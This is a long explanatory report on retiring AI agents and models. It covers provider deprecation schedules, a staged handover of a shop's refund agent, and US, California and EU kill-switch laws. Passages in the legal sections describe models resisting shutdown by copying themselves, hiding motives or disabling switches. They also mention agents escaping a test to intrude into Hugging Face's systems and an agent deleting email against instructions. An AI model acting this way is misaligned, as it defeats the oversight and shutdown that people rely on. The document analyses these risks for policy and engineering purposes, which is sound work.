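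| Provider | What it publishes | What happens to a call after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Minimum notice periods and a shutdown date for each model | It fails |
| Anthropic | Tentative retirement dates and "not sooner than" dates | It fails |
| Google | Earliest possible shutdown dates | It fails or, for some models, goes to a newer model |

Google's rerouting applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash from 1 December 2026. An agent that calls either model keeps working, but TecAdmin warns that its answers, speed and cost will change. Rerouting suits an agent that summarises news articles. For the refund agent, an error is probably safer, because the requests would wait in the inbox while a person investigated. With rerouting, a model that nobody at the shop has tested would start approving payments, and the shop might notice only when the amounts looked odd.

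Amazon and Google set their own schedules for Claude models on their clouds, so a customer who buys Claude through one of them has to check that company's dates instead of Anthropic's.

Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models after it stops serving them, so it could bring a retired model back. Calls to a retired model through Anthropic's interface still fail, though, so preserving the weights does not keep an agent running.

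### GPT-4o and the limits of notice

OpenAI did bring one back. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, restored it after users protested, and retired it again in 2026. Developers who used GPT-4o through the API had a different timetable:

| Version of GPT-4o | End date in the API |
|---|---|
| The version tuned for ChatGPT | 17 February 2026, after three months' notice |
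| The first dated version, from May 2024 | 23 October 2026, after six months' notice |
| Remaining dated versions | 14 January 2027 |

The removal in August 2025 therefore affected people who chatted with GPT-4o, but not programs that called it. OpenAI could reverse the decision quickly because it was still serving the model to developers. A shutdown like that of the Assistants API, after which developers could no longer fetch their stored conversations, would have been harder to undo.

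OpenAI now announces a model's retirement date in advance. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 will leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, and that OpenAI generally intends to retire models "two generations back" to free computing power for newer ones. Users protested again, with one calling GPT-5.6 the only model usable for cybersecurity research and another calling it the last great model for writing.

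A few social media comments do not show how common these views are, but they suggest that advance notice deals with only part of the problem. Notice prevents a surprise like the one in August 2025, yet people who prefer the old model's style still lose it. Companies that have adjusted their instructions to a model's behavior over many months can be attached to it for a similar reason. The December removal also applies to Codex and ChatGPT Work, the products in which OpenAI's customers use agents, so a company that works through them cannot keep GPT-5.6 there by asking for it.

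### Pinned versions and aliases

A developer who calls a model through an API can use either a pinned name or an alias. A pinned name, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", refers to one fixed version. An alias, such as "gpt-5" or a name ending in "latest", refers to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it. An agent that uses an alias can therefore start behaving differently even if its developer has changed nothing.

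Pinning prevents such changes until the version retires. An alias may stop working at the same time, since providers often move an alias between versions of one model but not to that model's successor. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that calls to plain "gpt-5" will fail after the shutdown, just like calls to the dated version. A careful shop would pin the version that pays refunds and let a test copy follow the alias, so that it sees changes before they affect refunds.

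Before the shop can change the model's name, it has to find where the name is used. TecAdmin recommends searching program code, settings and scheduled scripts, then places a code search would miss, such as secret stores. It also advises keeping the name in a single setting, so that the next change affects one line.

When a model is shut down, any fine-tuned version of it, meaning one that a company has trained further on its own examples, stops working the same day, and the company has to repeat the training on a successor. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. From 6 January 2027 even active customers cannot start new training jobs, so a company that loses a fine-tuned model after that date may have to get the same results through instructions alone.

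### Why a better model can break an agent

Benchmark scores measure a model's average performance on other people's tasks. An agent also depends on details that no benchmark covers, the simplest of which are technical. According to TecAdmin, GPT-5 accepted a "minimal" reasoning setting. The lowest setting on its recommended successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, is "low", and the model rejects requests that turn reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, the successor to GPT-5 mini, can call tools only through the Responses API. A refund agent using the older Chat Completions interface could still get text from Terra but could not look up an order.

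Such failures are easy to find because they produce errors, but changes in behaviour are harder to notice. Suppose the refund agent writes a note for the clerk whenever it passes on a difficult claim, and the clerk relies on the dates in it. Some users quoted by TechRadar complain that GPT-6 summarises too much. If they are right, a successor could decide more claims correctly but leave the dates out of its notes.

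The price can also rise. Terra costs four times as much as GPT-5 mini for input and two and a half times as much for output. An agent that reads 100 million tokens (pieces of words) and writes 10 million each month would cost $150 a month on Terra, compared with $45 on GPT-5 mini. On GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, it would cost $15. TecAdmin suggests testing Luna first for simple, high-volume work.

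Meanwhile, the recommended successor may change. In June, OpenAI directed GPT-5's users to GPT-5.6 Sol. By 13 November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, and by 1 December GPT-6.2 Sol. A company that switched in June moved to a model that OpenAI was about to remove from ChatGPT, though not from the API. If it had waited for GPT-6.2 Sol, it would have had about ten days for testing. It seems best to pick the model recommended when testing begins and stay with it until the move is complete.

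### Handing over one agent, with dates

Suppose the shop's refund agent runs on the Assistants API and handles 200 requests a day. The shop has built a successor on the Responses API and wants to finish well before 26 August 2026. It could proceed as follows:

| Date in 2026 | What the shop does | Which agent can pay refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Copies all threads into its own database and saves every new message there | Old |
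| 8 June | Gives the successor the same requests as the old agent, but no payment token | Old |
| 22 June | Lets the successor handle 5 per cent of new requests, with an identity and token of its own | Both, for different requests |
| 6 July | Raises the share to half | Both, for different requests |
| 20 July | Sends all new requests to the successor; the old agent only finishes its open cases | Both, for different requests |
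| 3 August | Passes the last open cases to a clerk and suspends the old agent | Successor |
| 17 August | Revokes the old agent's credentials and removes its timer and identity | Successor |
| 26 August | Has nothing left to do when OpenAI shuts down the API | Successor |

From 8 to 21 June both agents decide every claim, but only the old one acts on its decisions. A clerk reviews the cases where they disagree. The shop gets 2,800 comparisons in these two weeks, so if the new agent makes a particular serious mistake in one claim out of 500, the clerk should see it five or six times.

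The comparison cannot show whether the successor pays correctly, because the successor has not paid anyone yet. Giving it a small share of real work tests this. At 5 per cent, it handles about 140 requests in two weeks, which is enough to find a payment tool that regularly fails, and the small share limits the damage if one does. This trial is a poor test for rare mistakes, since the chance of seeing the one-in-500 error even once is only about 24 per cent. A shop that skips the comparison and relies on the trial will probably miss that error.

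The shop has to divide the requests so that the two agents never work on the same one. It could send the successor every order whose number ends in 00 to 04. A customer who writes twice about one order then reaches the same agent both times. As a second safeguard, both agents should send the payment provider the same key for the same refund, so that the provider can refuse a repeat. Khan's gate blocks repeats in the same way within a single system.

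With **draining**, the old agent accepts no new requests after 20 July but finishes those it has begun. Its timer therefore has to keep running, but only for a list of open cases. A case would stay open forever if a customer never sent the photograph she promised, so the shop sets an end date and gives any remaining cases to a clerk.

The successor needs the old agent's notes on past cases, possibly in another format. Scheduled jobs should move one at a time, and each job's old timer should be off before the new one starts. If a refund agent also emails a weekly report, an hour's gap between timers does no harm, but an overlap could send the report twice. An overlap in a job that pays out money would be expensive because it could duplicate payments.

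**Rollback.** Until 17 August the shop can return to the old agent if the successor fails. It first has to suspend the successor, then add the messages that have arrived since 20 July to the old agent's threads, or the old agent will make decisions without them. A shop that switches on 25 August has only one day to discover a mistake before OpenAI's shutdown permanently ends this option, which is the main reason to finish weeks earlier.

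The shop revokes the old agent's access last because a rollback would need it. The drawback is that the suspended agent keeps its permissions for those two weeks. The shop should put the 17 August revocation in somebody's calendar before the move starts. Short-lived tokens that the agent already holds may work for a little longer after that.

The procedure takes eleven weeks and a good deal of a clerk's time. A small shop could shorten it by replaying old requests to the successor instead of waiting for new ones, as long as the test copy cannot make payments.

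### When a business dispute sets the date

Cursor, the coding program, nearly lost access to OpenAI's models because it had changed owners. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed ending the supply of models on 12 November. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner.

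OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It cited a contract that Twitter had broken after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk's admission under oath that his company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, which it described as the maximum under the contract, and decided not to supply new models in the meantime. OpenAI promises six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but this did not help Cursor's users because the models were not being retired.

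Developers could have connected Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) points out that this would have worked for chat and for agents inside the editor, but not for background agents or automations. Those run unattended, so their owners were the least likely to notice a failure quickly.

Cursor could probably have absorbed the loss of OpenAI's models. In The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), Cursor co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5 per cent and said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". A platform that offers models from several suppliers is better protected than one with a single supplier, but a customer whose agent is pinned to an OpenAI model still has to move it.

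The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November and, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* (2026), set no new end date. On 2 December it announced an agreement that keeps its models in the program, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) adds that customers now also get the GPT-6 models, including Astra, OpenAI's most capable one.

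OpenAI said the deal includes stronger protections for the use of its models and their outputs but gave no details. Clubic relays speculation that OpenAI did not want to give up a popular coding tool before its planned stock market listing. Developers who had moved their agents by November had done work that turned out to be unnecessary, but for three weeks they had no way of knowing whether access would last until Christmas. The sensible way to prepare for such a dispute is to set up and test a fallback but leave it switched off, since this takes less work than a full move and the fallback remains useful if the two companies settle.

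### The runbook for retirement

An old agent is easy to forget once its successor works. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* warns of retired agents that keep running with active permissions long after they have been replaced. AWS recommends that every agent have a named owner responsible for eventually retiring it, and that companies check every quarter for agents that should be retired.

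AWS divides an agent's life into five stages: development, pilot, production, deprecated and decommissioned. A deprecated agent still works, but nobody may connect anything new to it, so the number of things to disconnect stops growing. The four states that Surapani and colleagues propose don't include this stage. AWS has no suspended stage, which the shop needs between 3 and 17 August. A company could reasonably use both a deprecated and a suspended stage.

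For the last step, AWS recommends a runbook, a prepared procedure that software carries out to remove the agent's resources, revoke its permissions, update the registry and notify systems that depend on the agent. Someone should check which systems those are before the runbook starts. The shop's accounting program, for example, may read the refund agent's daily totals. If nobody checks, the totals stop, and the accountant may take an empty file to mean there were no refunds.

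AWS wants these steps automated because people skip items on a checklist. However, a wrong name in the registry could cause the automation to remove a working agent, so a person should confirm the target first. The runbook can also act only on agents listed in the registry. Agents that employees build with no-code tools may be missing from it, so AWS includes them in the quarterly review.

### What remains

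AWS's procedure ends an agent's access, but the agent's past work stays in other people's files and habits. Frimpong calls such remains "debris". Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, distinguishes six kinds, which would look like this in the shop:

| Kind of debris | After the refund agent's retirement |
|---|---|
| Data | Customer records still contain its label "repeat claimant" |
| Procedure | Clerks still sort claims by the categories it used |
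| Capability | Nobody remembers how to judge a photograph of a broken vase |
| Equity | Customers whom it wrongly refused are still out of pocket |
| Accountability | The shop and the agent's supplier each consider the other responsible |
| Legitimacy | Customers distrust the shop's next automated system |

Data deserve the most attention in a replacement because the handover passes any errors in them to the new agent. If the old agent wrongly labelled a customer a repeat claimant, its successor treats the label as fact and may refuse her next claim. A better model does not solve this, since the record doesn't show that the label was a guess. The shop should mark the notes that the old agent wrote itself, so that the successor can treat them as unconfirmed.

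Suppliers may also hold copies of customers' data. The photo agent's operator may have kept pictures of customers' living rooms, and messages in the old agent's threads may still be on the provider's servers even though the shop can no longer retrieve them. Closing the interface doesn't fulfil a customer's request to delete her data, so the shop should arrange deletion with each supplier while it still has access.

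Frimpong discusses a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men, but concedes that nobody has documented any effect on Amazon's hiring since then. His stronger example is the Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, two years after the authority stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

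That case shows that wrong decisions outlast the system behind them, but not how much of the harm came from the algorithm and how much from the officials who acted on its scores. The algorithm only produced scores and could not act on them. An agent that pays or refuses claims directly leaves more decisions that no person has reviewed, and a customer who accepted a wrong refusal will not complain about it later.

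Frimpong proposes that organisations keep a record of the decisions a system influenced, review what went wrong, give affected people a way to contest the results, and name someone who remains responsible after the withdrawal. The shop, for example, could keep the list of refused claims and have a clerk recheck a sample. This work costs money and may reveal debts to customers, so a company has a motive to skip it. Frimpong therefore expects organisations to adopt his procedure only if regulators or large buyers require it.

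## Laws that require a means of stopping

Frimpong expects companies to clean up after a retired system only if they are forced to. So far, few laws even require companies to be able to stop one. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

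The United States has no federal law requiring a means of stopping AI agents. NIST's framework is voluntary. When the government wanted Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, it used export controls. A bill that would create a specific power has been before the House of Representatives since July.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. According to the press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". The text of the bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is more precise. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to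 issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

1. stop inference, the computation with which a model produces its output;
2. end users' access to the system;
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
4. shut the system down.

The Secretary has to consider some milder measures but need not require them. These include throttling, disabling a single capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. They would become duties only if the Secretary's rules included them, though Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* presents some of them as duties already.

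The third ability is the most useful for stopping a single agent, because the provider could cut off the online shop's account and keep serving everyone else. It also avoids the difficulty Anthropic had in June, since providers already record which account makes each call.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example through an API, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The shop would therefore have no duties under the bill, but its model provider might. The bill also covers companies that build someone else's model into their own product if they pass the revenue test, which could include a large coding platform.

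If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the bill would not cover new models at first, when people know least about them. For example, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release, when the model had no revenue from the previous year. The Secretary could close this gap when updating the definitions of covered companies and systems, which the bill requires every year.

### When the government could order a stop

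The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
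- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company would have to report any such incident within 15 days of learning about it. The last category is very broad and, read literally, could include the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email against her instructions, if its model was expensive enough to be covered. A provider with hundreds of millions of users might have many such incidents to report. The yearly update would not solve this, because it does not extend to the definition of an incident.

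The government could also use the power only after an incident had happened, although Lieu, the bill's sponsor, writes that it could act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". Researchers' success in bypassing Fable 5's safeguards would probably not count as an incident, so the bill would not have authorised the June order.

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this may exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test at OpenAI. A lawyer could argue that the attack is still covered, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, and because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a court could well decide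 that the term covers the test, ExploitGym.

This is awkward because lawmakers cite the incident as a reason for the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The likely explanation is that they wrote the bill first. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The date also weakens a criticism in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill may be a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

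After receiving an order, the company would have to act as soon as practicable. It would carry out the stop itself, and the department would get no direct access to the company's servers, as Anadolu Agency notes. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance, for instance by audit or inspection.

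A company that objected to the order could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for breaking the law in general and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe that amount after 25 days.

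The bill has no procedure for lifting an order, so a company that had repaired its model would have to persuade the Secretary or the court without knowing what standard it had to meet. The decision to restart is at least as important as the decision to stop, as OpenAI's resumption of its tests on 7 July showed.

On 26 November the bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, he can reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control the House and he will be one of their leaders.

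### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch, but the company alone would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). A single objection blocks such a request, so the outcome does not show how a majority would have voted.

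WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two further proposals. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government could then act before any harm occurred, even if nobody outside the company was using the model yet. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced on 9 September, would have NIST write guidelines for finding, tracking and controlling AI agents. This proposal comes closest to addressing agents that their owners have forgotten, though guidelines alone would not give anyone the power to stop them.

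### California's full shutdown

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement, SB 1047, two years before Congress considered one. The bill would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant they could stop training the model and stop running it and its derivatives, as far as they controlled them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents.

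After the summer's incidents, Newsom returned to the idea. On 18 September 2026 he ordered two state agencies to recommend safety measures within two months, including a way to require a kill switch (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The order does not require companies to install one (CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026)).

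Newsom presented the result on 18 November. It recommends that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days.

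Some of the recommendations fill gaps in the federal bill. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and lift the order once the danger has passed. The state's emergency office would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance. A company would have to obey while a court reviewed the order, but it could ask for a temporary injunction.

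The state has none of these powers yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Congress might still override them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in force.

### The EU's stop button

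Under Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, which Perez quotes, a person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The provider has to build this function, and the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) assigns the person who may press the button. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but an agent that pays refunds for an online shop would probably not count.

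Perez objects that laws requiring a means of stopping a system seldom specify who may stop it, when, or what a safe state is. A safe state is difficult to define for an agent, because it may be stopped after paying a customer but before recording the payment.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal only keeps a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, so a provider could withdraw an agent and leave every installed copy running. A recall aims to get back, take out of service or disable a system that deployers already have. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 was closer to a recall because it ended existing customers' use.

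Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, meaning one that can serve many different uses. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These measures apply to the model, whereas an order under the US bill could be limited to one customer's account.

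The Commission has had its powers over these models since 2 August 2026. Under the 2026 amendments, the high-risk duties in Articles 14 and 20 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

| Law or proposal | Who must be able to stop the system | Who outside the company may order a stop | Status |
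|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies offering the costliest systems | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies selling advanced models | Nobody | Blocked on the Senate's fast track |
| California's recommendations | Developers of large AI systems | State officials | Need legislation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The deployer's staff, with a function that the provider builds | National authorities | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
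| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No separate duty | European Commission | In force |

### How often anybody stops a harmful system

To see what happens in practice, Perez also had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, following rules set in advance. Perez kept 1,213 of them for analysis and found no stop in about 970, or roughly 80 per cent. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, Perez identified what was missing.

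| Type of harm or system | What was mostly missing |
|---|---|
| Informational, economic and societal harm | Legal or institutional authority to stop the system |
| Physical harm | Technical capacity to stop it |
| Agentic systems | Technical capacity to stop it |

A law can give someone the authority to stop a system that spreads false information where nobody had it before. For agents, however, an official's order achieves little until somebody has built a control that works. This fits Khan's finding that several popular frameworks do not reliably cancel their own runs.

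The 80 per cent figure comes from incidents in which AI caused harm, so it does not measure how often stop controls fail. Such a collection may leave out systems that somebody stopped in time, and a report may describe the harm without mentioning how it ended. Using two models guards against errors specific to one, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. Whether a stop "was possible" is a judgement about something that did not happen, and its accuracy depends on the quality of the incident report.

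Even with working controls and clear authority, people may not stop a system when they should. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. OpenAI's staff could likewise have stopped ExploitGym on 27 June but decided they did not need to. Perez therefore wants the law to specify what evidence should trigger a stop and whose knowledge counts, as well as who has the authority to stop a system and what the technology can interrupt.

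### Harm from the stop itself

Using a mandatory switch can also cause harm. Paul warned the Senate that Kennedy's bill might affect AI throughout the economy and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu's bill usually wouldn't cover the maker of such software, because the company would be too small. But if its model came from a covered company, an order to that company could still stop the software.

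Lieu replies that the response is "graduated by design", with a shutdown only if lesser measures would not work. The text partly supports him. An order must be proportionate, and the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. But the Secretary would not have to adopt the graduated scheme, and the bill does not require hospitals or other customers to prepare a fallback. A provider cannot prepare one for them, because only the customer knows whether a clerk or a different model could take over.

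Switching an agent to an earlier model can also defeat the purpose of the order, because the agent keeps its payment key. Somebody should check how the earlier model behaves before letting the agent continue.

Critics also worry that officials would misuse the power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Reason that the measure is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve a cyber intrusion. This is a real concern because "loss of control" is a broad term, which a government could use, for example, to justify shutting down a company it dislikes.

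The bill offers more protection than Anthropic had in June, because it names the grounds for an order, requires a report to Congress and provides for court review. Its weakness is that a company would lose its customers' trust and much of its revenue while it waited for a decision. California's plan is better on this point because it ends the order when the danger ends and allows a temporary injunction. A tighter definition of loss of control would also help.

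Thierer is probably right that the government could seldom act fast enough to stop an intrusion. The agents were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found out a week later. Even if the bill had applied, OpenAI would have had until early August to report the incident. California's 48-hour deadline would have required a report by about 22 July, too late to stop the intrusion but early enough for the state to check whether OpenAI had shut everything down.

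His other concern is a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. This could easily happen if a company could comply just by showing that it can switch off a model when nothing is wrong. Courts may give companies a reason to do more. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If such lawsuits succeed, a company could be liable for harm even if it had a working switch.

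### Agents and copies that an order does not reach

An order under Lieu's bill would go to the company that offers the AI system. If that company only supplies the refund agent's model, it has no control over the timer, the stored keys or the nightly batch. The duty to notify users helps, because the shop would learn that it has work to do. But the bill does not require the shop to do that work, and the shop cannot make the payment provider cancel the batch.

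The EU Act divides the task more evenly, at least for high-risk systems. The provider builds the stop function and the deployer operates it. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a serious risk must also suspend its use and inform the provider. But the agent may have delegated work to a third company that neither of them controls. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each site where it can be halted. For the refund agent, those sites would include the model provider, the shop and the payment provider. This duty would cover much more of the agent's activity, but it would also impose costs on small companies that Lieu's bill deliberately leaves out.

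Copies of a model outside the company's control are even harder to stop. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that an AI model may resist a shutdown by copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives or disabling the switch. It reports that models have been caught trying all three, though this does not mean that any has escaped. A company's switch would not stop a copy on somebody else's computer, whether the model copied itself there or someone downloaded weights the developer had published. Lieu's bill might not cover a developer that publishes weights but offers no hosted service.

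According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable. It recommends working out containment procedures with cloud providers and having independent experts regularly test whether a model can resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself elsewhere. Perez would likewise let authorities order a stop at the infrastructure level. A cloud provider can switch off a machine without the developer's help if it knows which one to switch off. A copy on a private computer, or on a server in a country that ignores the order, would keep running.

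These limits are a reason not to rely on the switch alone, but it can still be useful. Most customers' agents call a model that runs on its provider's computers, so requiring providers to be able to stop serving a particular account or model would cover those agents.

### Withdrawing an agent's authority by contract

A company can agree with its suppliers on how to stop an agent even if no statute requires it. For example, the shop's contract could require the imaging company to discard queued photographs within five minutes of notice and confirm in writing that it has done so. The shop could enforce this in court without proving that its refund agent threatened a catastrophe.

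People usually enforce contracts through letters and lawsuits, which work more slowly than an agent does. Blycha and colleagues propose listing each agent in a legal registry that ties it to an identified person or company. A "smart legal instrument", a contract that software can check, would set out what the agent may do, and the system would check it while the agent is working. They call revoking an agent's authority this way "the legal kill switch". In the shop, an administrator could revoke the refund agent's authority at 10:00, and a payment provider that checked the instrument before each refund would refuse the next one.

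Technically, this is a fence, and it works only where a service checks the instrument before acting. The legal part also addresses who is responsible. Today's protocols can show that an agent had permission to make a call, but Blycha and colleagues point out that they do not establish who is legally responsible for it. With a dated revocation on record, the shop could argue that the payment provider should bear the cost of any refund the provider pays at 10:05.

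That argument would be weaker against a customer who did not know of the revocation. If the agent promises her a refund at 10:05, she has good reason to believe it speaks for the shop. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. The shop would therefore have to revoke the agent's authority and also remove it from the customer chat.

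The registry and the instruments are a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list testing them in practice as an open question. They also name participants outside the framework as a limit. A contract binds only those who agree to it, so the shop can bind its payment provider and the imaging company, but not a thief who has copied the agent's key.
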